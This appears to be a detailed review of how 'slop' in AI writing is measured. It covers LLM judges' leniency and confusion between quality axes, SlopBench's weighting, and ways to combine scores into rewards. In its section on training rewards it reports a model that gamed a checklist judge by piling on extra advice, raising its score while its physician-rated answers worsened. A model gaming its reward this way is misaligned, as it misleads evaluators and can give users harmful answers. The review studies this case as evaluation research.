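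Tone has measures for two of its sub-codes. For Verbosity, Shaib and colleagues count words and calculate average sentence length, which penalizes a long article full of facts. For Word Complexity they use readability grades, such as the Gunning fog index:

> fog index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score is meant to be the years of schooling a reader needs. The guide's sentence about phenolic compounds has 14 words, 9 of them long, and scores about 31. "Some plants contain chemicals that protect them from microbes" scores about 8. The index detects the fault well in this case, but it would give the guide's sentence the same score in a botany journal, where the sentence might be fine.

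### The axes that have no reliable measure

Shaib and colleagues rely on people to score Relevance, Factuality, Coherence and most of Tone. Checking facts by machine is especially hard when there is no source document to compare with. For relevance, they cite Clarke and Dietz, who found that GPT-4o couldn't reliably replace human assessors.

| Axis | Automatic measure | Example of what it misses |
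|---|---|---|
| Density | Token entropy, idea density | Filler with many adjectives |
| Relevance | None | – |
| Factuality | None | – |
| Bias | Share of subjective words | Whose opinion it is |
| Structure | Compression ratio, templates per token | A fact repeated in new words |
| Coherence | None | – |
| Tone | Length, readability grades | Overconfidence, wrong level of formality |

Relevance, Coherence and Tone have no automatic score, although they are three of the five codes that significantly predicted the editors' verdicts on whether a text was slop. Without a coherence score, nobody can use the automatic measures to test whether coherence and density are separate.

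The existing measures also overlap. Sentence length counts toward Verbosity and is part of the fog index, so splitting a long sentence improves both scores. Shaib and colleagues found moderate to high correlations among many of the measures. They say they want to validate a combination of measures rather than each one alone. A combination may be enough to predict a verdict, but a score for a single axis has to be valid by itself.

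### Predicting the editors' verdicts

Shaib and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the slop verdict. In the first version of the paper, classifiers using the existing measures scored 0.52 on the news articles and 0.55 on the short answers, compared with about 0.25 and 0.27 for guessing. In the revised version, they also tried syntax features, such as the share of each part of speech, the depth of sentence structure and the length of noun phrases. They reported results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop, so guessing would score 0.5. Syntax features alone reached 0.64 and 0.68 on the two sets of texts.

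The revised version says that standard measures fail to capture the editors' preferences and that syntax recovers some of the performance. But the appendix says that the standard measures did best on the news articles, and that the result for syntax on the short answers has a wide confidence interval. Syntax is also commonly used to identify authors, and the news set mixed human and machine writing, so the classifier may have learned who wrote a text as well as how good it was. Even a perfect prediction would not tell an editor what to fix, because editors don't repair an article by changing features such as its share of prepositions.

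A reward model trained on professional edits did little better. Shaib and colleagues ran the writing-quality model from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* on their texts, and most scored between 5.5 and 7.5. The scores correlated with the slop verdict at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for the short answers, so they accounted for about 6 and 2 percent of its variation. They correlated more strongly with the number of marked spans, at 0.48 for news and 0.19 for the short answers.

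This weakness is partly due to the editors' poor agreement on the verdicts, since no model can closely match contradictory labels. The higher correlation with span counts on news suggests that the model responds to some of the same faults, but its single score can't show which ones.

### Asking language models to find slop

Language models can read for meaning, so they might be able to score the axes that have no formula. Shaib and colleagues gave the guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and asked whether each text was slop:

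| Judge | Texts called slop | Share of those that people also called slop | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 38% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 25% | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 42% | 0.03 |

People had called about 35 percent of the texts slop, so GPT-5's choices were hardly better than picking texts at random. But the editors agreed with one another about as poorly, with kappas of −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs across both kinds of text. The models' near-zero kappas therefore don't show that they were worse judges than a second editor would have been. Because the editors disagreed so much, nobody can validate a judge against their verdicts.

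The models were much more lenient than the editors, though their leniency may depend heavily on the model and prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as accurate or not. Design choices rarely changed the models' accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points and switching models changed it by up to 56.1.

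In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's, but all 12 had similar correlations with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who changes judges halfway through a project could therefore see density scores fall even though the texts haven't changed. Averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate.

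Shaib and colleagues also asked the models to mark spans. GPT-5's marks overlapped little with the editors'. Precision is the share of the model's marked characters that the editors also marked, and recall is the share of the editors' marked characters that the model also marked. Without examples, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11 according to the paper's results table, but 0.08 and 0.12 according to its text. Showing GPT-5 up to five worked examples barely changed which passages it marked. A small Qwen model that Shaib and colleagues trained on annotated spans did better, with a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.22, but still missed most of what the editors marked.

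The judges' explanations were less varied than the editors' codes. Shaib and colleagues counted three-word phrases in o3-mini's reasons and sorted them by axis. Complaints about density dominated, while coherence, tone and relevance came up much less often than among the editors. This is probably due in part to the models' version of the guide, which had no Verbosity entry.

### Prompting for one code at a time

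In a further experiment, GPT-5 received only the part of the guide for a single code and looked for that fault alone. The appendix compares how often people and GPT-5 found each fault in an article:

| Code | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 32% | 100% |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% |
| Factuality | 23% | 73% |
| Bias | 14% | 91% |
| Structure | 55% | 68% |
| Coherence | 32% | 82% |
| Tone | 56% | 77% |

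A judge that finds low density in every article doesn't help identify which ones are padded. Most of the percentages match multiples of 1/22, so the comparison seems to cover only about 22 articles, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-5 detects whether an article contains any Bias with an F1 score of 0.84, which would be very good. At the level of articles, F1 is twice the share that both GPT-5 and people marked, divided by the sum of the shares each marked. In the appendix, people marked 14% of articles and GPT-5 marked 91%. Even if GPT-5 marked every article that people did, F1 would be 2 × 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.91), or about 0.27. This score and the appendix rates can't both be right if they describe the same articles. Until Shaib and colleagues explain the difference, 0.84 isn't good evidence that GPT-5 can detect bias.

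GPT-5's explanations add to the doubt because they seem to contradict its marks. It marked most articles for faults in Factuality and Relevance, but the phrases it used most often in its explanations included "no clear factual inaccuracies" and "the article stays focused".

### Tests of newer judges

These models date from 2025. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer ones, though on other lists of criteria. It used GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster and cheaper ranges. The judges made 5,003 judgments on nine sets of texts that people had already rated. The comparison also included Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no explanation.

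On all seven sets with graded criteria, these four judges agreed more with one another than with people. For essays by learners of English, their average agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human ratings, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The three language models matched the human rating exactly on only 14 to 30 percent of those judgments, while one human rater matched the others 51 percent of the time.

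The language models did better on long answers to questions from Reddit, where they matched the human label 65 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a single human rater. However, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched it 68 percent of the time. On another set of texts, always giving the same rating beat all three language models.

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unreliable human labels or a shared strictness could explain why the judges agree. Whatever the cause, agreement between several judges doesn't prove that a density score measures density, because the judges may share a mistake. Higher-priced models from the same companies repeated many of the errors.

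### How judges confuse the axes

A judge may notice a fault and still record it on the wrong axis. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), by Hu, Gao and colleagues, tested this by damaging one quality at a time. They took 1,000 texts, such as short summaries, and made 18 kinds of change to each. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each change should affect. GPT-3.5 then rated the original and changed texts on 11 criteria, using five-point scales. Four of the changes lowered its average ratings as follows:

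| Change | Coherence | Grammar | Informativeness | Absence of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap sentences | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Add spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.65 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Contradict the source | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

The last row shows the confusion most clearly. A summary that says Apple is the best brand, when the speaker in the source prefers other brands, is false but grammatical. GPT-3.5 still lowered the summary's grammar rating by almost three points. Swapping sentences should have lowered coherence but had almost no effect. Sentence order may have mattered less in these short texts than it would in an article, but people still thought the swap should affect the rating.

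GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage but was also more likely to change unrelated ratings. Longer definitions of the criteria barely changed the models' ratings, even though they brought people's judgments closer to what the researchers expected. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. These models are now outdated, but if newer ones still behave this way, sharper boundaries between the slop codes would help editors much more than they would help automated judges.

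A later study, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer et al., 2025), suggests that the problem continued. On Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their answers, it found correlations above 0.93 between a judge's scores on different criteria, so the separate scores were close to a single score.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether a judge's overall verdict followed from those scores, a property they call schematic adherence. As *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the method, the researcher fits a regression:

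> overall verdict = constant + weight₁ × score₁ + … + weightₖ × scoreₖ + error

A second regression adds squares and products of the scores, and the researcher keeps whichever regression fits better. It explained 74% of the variation for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges* attributes the unexplained variation to factors outside the stated criteria. Some of it could be noise, since the regression would also explain little of the variation for a judge whose verdicts change from one run to the next.

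High correlations between criteria don't prove that a judge confuses them either, because good answers are often good in several ways. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes a similar point about reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists with known correct verdicts. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones, although Claude got 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong. In simulations at the same error rate, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A figure calculated only from a judge's scores thus depends on the texts as well as the judge. To interpret a correlation of 0.93, researchers would need to know how strongly the criteria correlate when careful people rate the same answers.

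Sunkavalli made that kind of comparison for halo. The study measured how strongly a rater's scores on different criteria still correlated after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the rater's strictness. In the comparison planned in advance, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. But the judges graded Portuguese essays and the human raters graded English ones, using different criteria.

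When Sunkavalli had the judges grade English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed, and the judges showed less halo. On one set of essays the typical judge had a halo value of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set the typical judge had 0.37, and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison came only after a reviewer had criticized the first. The human raters' values also rose a good deal when the statistical model included the judges. So there is no good evidence that judges have more halo than trained people, but people have enough of it that a judge that matched them would still not keep the axes separate.

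### Whether a judge notices the right change

Low halo isn't sufficient, because a judge that gave random scores on each axis would have none. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measured two things for each judge:

> S = share of edits that leave the quality unchanged after which the verdict also stays the same
>
> R = share of edits that change the quality after which the verdict also changes

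A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so neither number means much alone. The quality tested was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further, and only edits with a clear majority counted.

Seven judges rarely reacted to harmless edits (average S of 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered (average R of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.56, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.09.

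The judges missed some kinds of overclaiming more than others. In the invented claim "These shoes may help runners on hilly courses", changing "hilly courses" to "all courses" widens the scope, while changing "may help" to "help" strengthens the claim. The judges noticed 38 percent of changes in scope and 26 percent of changes in strength, and every judge was better at scope. They noticed 21 percent of deleted hedges. In the slop taxonomy, overconfidence is a defect of Tone, so these judges would miss many Tone defects where a cautious claim had become a confident one.

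The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better. The study also tested only one quality, so it doesn't show whether deleting a hedge would wrongly change the score for another, such as coherence.

Chen and colleagues also tried to pad some claims without changing their meaning. The model that wrote the edits used phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. Even after the researchers filtered these out, annotators disagreed about whether adding a description changed the claim. Agreement on the two kinds of edit that added length fell below the required level, so the researchers dropped both. Anyone who tests a density judge by padding good answers will face the same problem.

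High agreement with human preferences can hide this kind of insensitivity. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of two competing answers, such as length and punctuation. The predictors identified the preferred answer in 55 to 67 percent of cases on four public datasets. A judge could therefore do moderately well on such data while relying mainly on length and formatting.

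### One criterion or the whole list

Researchers often give a judge one criterion per prompt to limit halo, and some evidence suggests this works. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call, the typical halo value fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. This drop doesn't show that the separate scores are more accurate, since adding random error to each score would also weaken the correlations.

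Rao and Callison-Burch compared giving judges one criterion at a time with giving them the whole list, using the same wording. Under both methods, the judges agreed more with one another than with people on the graded criteria. Prompting for each criterion separately may therefore keep the scores separate without bringing them much closer to human ratings.

Asking a judge about a single fault may also encourage it to find that fault, as GPT-5's Density marks in every article suggest. A judge given the whole guide can decide that an article's main problem is its structure and leave a little padding unmarked. The editors did the same, following the guide's instruction to code only the most significant issues. Some of GPT-5's extra marks may therefore be real faults that the editors noticed but considered too minor to mark. Testing this would require giving the editors one code at a time as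 well.

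## Combining the scores or reporting them separately

An editor with seven scores for a draft still has to publish it or send it back, and a developer with two models still has to choose one. A single total makes such decisions quick, and how much it hides depends on how closely the axes are related. If two axes have a correlation of r, no single score can have a correlation with both of them higher than

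> √((1 + r) / 2)

Coherence and relevance had an estimated correlation of 0.86 in the SummEval ratings. A single score could therefore correlate with both at up to 0.96, and could replace them with little loss. This limit is 0.71 for unrelated axes and lower still for negatively correlated ones. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a reasoning test among 188 language models, so no combined score could have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

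Closely related axes cause a different problem, because a total counts their shared part twice. Sha and Zhao studied a public leaderboard where two of the six tests had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard's average gave one ability double weight. A sum of the slop codes would also count a repeated fact twice, once under Density and once under Structure.

### Which defects go with a slop verdict

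Weights for a total could come from readers' own verdicts. Shaib and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts an editor's yes-or-no slop verdict from the number of spans with each code. The weight for Density, for example, estimates how strongly one more Density span is associated with a slop verdict when the other counts stay the same. Across all the texts, Relevance, Density and Tone had the largest weights, but the results varied by genre and by annotator:

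| Data | Codes linked to a slop verdict |
|---|---|
| News articles | Coherence, Tone, Density, Relevance, Bias |
| Short answers | Factuality, Structure |
| Annotator 1 | Density, Relevance, Factuality, Bias |
| Annotator 2 | Density |
| Annotator 3 | None |

According to the paper's text, all seven codes are significant overall, but an appendix table marks only five. These are the same five codes as in the news row, so the table may show the news result by mistake.

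Shaib and colleagues conclude that readers of short answers value text that is "concise, well-organized, and factually sound" over polished prose. Only the claim about factual soundness follows from the regression. Density had no clear link to the verdict in short answers, and the Structure code covers repetition and formulaic writing, not disorganized text, which belongs under Coherence. The short answers also had only 192 marked spans across 123 readings, so a code could matter to readers without showing up in the regression.

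They also conclude that the annotators agree on verbosity as a core sign of slop, but the evidence for this is weak. Judging by the agreement figures, annotator 2 used Density in only 2 of the 55 shared texts. At that rate, the result for annotator 2 depends on about four of the 112 texts this annotator read. Annotator 3 used Density in nearly half of the shared texts, but it didn't significantly predict that annotator's verdict.

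### How the procedure could create the link

The same people gave the verdicts and the codes, and the guide's "if yes" wording may have discouraged them from marking texts they hadn't called slop. If they marked those texts less thoroughly, the codes would predict the verdict even if the defects hadn't influenced it.

Suppose an editor calls 40 of 100 texts slop, and half of the slop texts and half of the others are padded. If the editor marks all the padding, 20 slop texts and 30 others get a Density code. The code is then unrelated to the verdict, since 40 percent of the texts are slop with or without it. If the editor fails to mark half of the padded texts that aren't slop, 20 slop texts and 15 others get the code. Then 57 percent of the texts with a Density code are slop, compared with 31 percent of the rest.

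The published figures offer a partial check. The agreement on verdicts for news is consistent with annotators 1 and 3 each calling 15 of the 44 articles slop and annotator 2 calling 13. Annotator 3 marked Density in at least 24 of the 44, and so must have marked padding in at least nine articles that he or she hadn't called slop. Annotator 3's codes are also the only ones that don't predict the verdict. One would expect this if the link between codes and verdicts came partly from the procedure, although annotator 3 may have just given less consistent verdicts. The figures don't show how often the other two annotators marked texts they hadn't called slop.

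A better test would use one editor's codes to predict another editor's verdict on the 55 shared texts. The link would probably be much weaker, because the editors' verdicts hardly agreed. Until someone runs that test, the regression describes how three editors worked and is a poor source of weights for anyone else.

### SlopBench and its weights

Roongta and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026 and chose the weights for SlopBench themselves. They gave 18 models 112 hand-written tasks (30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chats and 28 social posts) and collected up to ten attempts at each, or 19,928 outputs. Software scores four surface features from 0 to 100, where higher is worse:

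- Length is the average proportion by which outputs exceed the task's word limit. A model whose outputs average twice the limit scores 100.
- Openers is the share of attempts at a task that start with the same five words, adjusted so that a model that never repeats an opening scores 0.
- Rhythm is how much less the paragraphs vary in length than those in human writing from the same medium.
- Stock phrases compares the rate of 16 constructions, such as "reach out", with the human rate. Each scores 0 at or below the human rate and 100 at three times that rate.

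The total for each kind of writing is

> 0.35 × length + 0.30 × openers + 0.20 × rhythm + 0.15 × stock phrases

and a model's overall score is the average of its four totals. The human essays and social posts have no usable paragraph breaks, so for those the formula drops rhythm and scales up the other weights.

Kimi K2.6 had the best (lowest) total, 21.1, and Mistral Large the worst, 40.6. Roongta and colleagues repeated the calculation with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large was worst in 97 percent of them and Kimi K2.6 best in 58 percent, but none of the 500 kept the full order of the 18 models. That is a strict test, since several models were within a tenth of a point of each other. For someone choosing a model, it matters more that Kimi K2.6 lost first place in 42 percent of the sets.

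The models' order also depends on the tasks. When the researchers resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large always kept its place, while DeepSeek V4 Pro could rank anywhere from 8th to 18th. DeepSeek's typical output was well within the length limit, but it answered a request for 25 to 70 words with three replies of over 2,100 words each. These gave it the worst length score of all the models, 19.2. If the penalty for each output had been capped, the score would have been 8.3.

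Some rankings are less sensitive to weights. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of how well models mix languages in fiction, found the same order of models after halving the weight of one of its four dimensions or dropping it. But removing a score can't change the order much when the models hardly differ on it, and in one of the test's two settings the twelve models differed by at most 0.061 on that dimension, compared with at least 0.282 on each of the others.

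### Why a weight isn't the same as influence

The same reasoning explains most of SlopBench's ranking. Length has the largest weight, but openers have far more effect because the models differ so much on them:

| Axis | Weight | Range across models | Weight × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | 16.5 | 5.8 |
| Openers | 0.30 | 66.4 | 19.9 |
| Rhythm | 0.20 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
| Stock phrases | 0.15 | 17.0 | 2.6 |

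Repeated openings account for almost all of the gap between Mistral Large and Kimi K2.6. A reader who sees only the formula would probably guess that length mostly determines the ranking.

Rescaling the axes so that each has the same range can make a ranking worse. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied scores from an LLM judge that checks answers against a list of criteria. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. The gap varied, so criteria with equal weights had unequal influence. When they rescaled the judge's raw scores to make every gap equal, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. One reason is that stretching the scores for a criterion the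 judge can barely assess also magnifies their random errors. Their method instead limits how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two answers.

### Two rankings from one team

Roongta and colleagues also run a public website that ranks the same models by slop. Its ranking correlates at only 0.21 with the one in their paper. The website's sloppiest model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranks tenth in the paper.

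The website instead stretches each axis so that the best model on the board gets the lowest possible score and the worst gets the highest. It also gives each of the four axes 15 percent of the weight and visitors' votes the remaining 40 percent.

The stretching and equal weights change the ranking considerably even without the votes. Applying them to the paper's axis averages gives a ranking that correlates at about 0.58 with the paper's, and makes GLM 5.2 the sloppiest model instead of Mistral Large. The votes presumably account for most of the remaining difference. They had almost no correlation with the paper's scores and may be mostly noise. In a simulation in which all 18 models were equally sloppy, 90 percent of a model's ratings fell within a range that also contained 15 of the 18 real ratings. The website's method also makes a model's score depend on its competitors. One unchanged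 model scored 24.6 on a board of 18 models and 21.8 on a board of 39.

A total also requires that a higher score on every axis mean worse writing. Roongta and colleagues considered an axis for lexical diversity because AI prose is commonly assumed to have a limited vocabulary, which the slop guide also lists as a fault. But all 18 models had more varied vocabulary than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. Some of this may be due to the short human messages, but the difference remained in emails, where the lengths were similar. If low diversity had counted as slop, every model's total would have improved relative to the human texts because of a feature that may have nothing to do with good writing. Mistral Large, for example, had about average diversity but repeated openings the most.

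Dropping the axis was sensible, but it shows that the researchers chose the axes partly after seeing results. They didn't register the weights in advance, and readers can't tell from the public files when they set the weights. All three researchers work for Slashy, which sells an AI email program and chooses models for it. They disclose this, publish their data and recommend reading the four scores separately.

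### Two texts that change places

Different weights can also reverse the order of two individual texts. Suppose a town's Mill Bridge reopens on Monday, and two invented texts report it. One is padded:

The Mill Bridge reopens on Monday.

The other has the wrong day:

> The Mill Bridge reopens on Tuesday. The repairs took six weeks. The repairs cost $2 million. The repairs end a long detour.

An annotator might give the padded text two Density codes and one Relevance code, and the wrong text one Factuality code and one Structure code. These codes can be scored with two sets of weights loosely based on the regression. The news weights give three points to each Coherence, Tone, Density, Relevance or Bias code and one point to any other code. The question-answering weights give three points to each Factuality or Structure code and one point to any other code.

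| | Padded text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defects | 3 | 2 |
| Score with news weights | 9 | 2 |
| Score with question-answering weights | 3 | 6 |

The padded text scores better as an answer to "When does the bridge reopen?" and worse as a news item, although no newspaper would want the item with the wrong day. Factuality may have had little weight in the news regression because errors are hard to spot in a long article, or because few articles contained any. Weights that describe readers' reactions can therefore be poor for deciding what to publish.

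### Choosing a method for comparing models

There are three main ways to use the scores. A profile reports each axis separately. A minimum score on an axis rules out any text that falls below it, however good the text is on the others. A weighted total combines all the scores, and the weights are easiest to defend when they are chosen for a stated purpose before anyone sees the results.

For a public comparison of models, a profile of separate scores is usually best, because readers have different purposes and the publisher can't choose weights that suit them all. A company that wants a total can choose its own weights and check whether small changes to them change the winner.

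A minimum score suits faults that other strengths can't make up for, such as a wrong date, but only if people or software can measure the fault reliably. A minimum for density would reject nearly half of the shared texts if annotator 3 applied it, hardly any if annotator 2 did, and every article if GPT-5 were used to check for that fault alone. Factuality is a better candidate, provided someone checks the facts.

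The harmonic mean is a compromise between a minimum and an ordinary average. For two scores where higher is better, it is

> 2 / (1/score₁ + 1/score₂)

Unlike an ordinary average, a harmonic mean penalizes uneven scores. A model that scores 50 on both of two axes gets 50 from either method, but one that scores 90 and 10 has an ordinary average of 50 and a harmonic mean of 18. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which compares 42 small models that handle images and text, uses a harmonic mean across its axes for this reason. Some models moved by up to ten places compared with their ranking under an ordinary average. However, an error in the lowest score affects the harmonic mean most, so an unreliable axis can decide the result.

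### Choosing a reward for training

Training usually needs a single number to compare several attempts, most often a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a weighted sum can fail. It trained a small language model on medical questions, with an LLM judge awarding points for each item on a checklist. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points by adding extra advice. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

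The training worked better when items earned points only if the answer met every item in their group. The score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9, still well below the untrained model's. Making the answers 42 percent shorter without changing the sum gave only 27.1, so length alone didn't explain the damage.

The medical result isn't direct evidence about prose. The weighted sum did no such harm in writing tasks, where two LLM judges almost always preferred the trained model's texts to the untrained model's. The paper doesn't establish why. The medical result is most relevant to writing in which one defect can make the rest useless, as the wrong day does in the bridge text.

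*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines minimums with weights. It sorts criteria into essential and additional ones and calculates

> reward = content check × format check × weighted sum

Each check is 0 or 1. The content check is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, and the format check is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. Better style can therefore raise the reward only if the answer meets the essential criteria.

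Strict minimums make training less efficient. When the medical study put all the items into one group, every attempt received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of attempts, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. A few firm minimums, with a weighted sum of the scores once those are met, would probably work better than a minimum on every axis.

### What an editor needs

An editor needs the codes and spans more than a total score, because the codes and spans show what to fix. A total may help an editor with a hundred drafts decide which to open first, and a minimum score on the factual-error axis can stop a draft from going out.

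Some systems produce both a combined score and separate results. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge gives a text a score and a written comment on each criterion. The training reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum, and the comments guide revision of the text. Since the judge writes the comments anyway, a developer who keeps only the total discards information that an editor could use.
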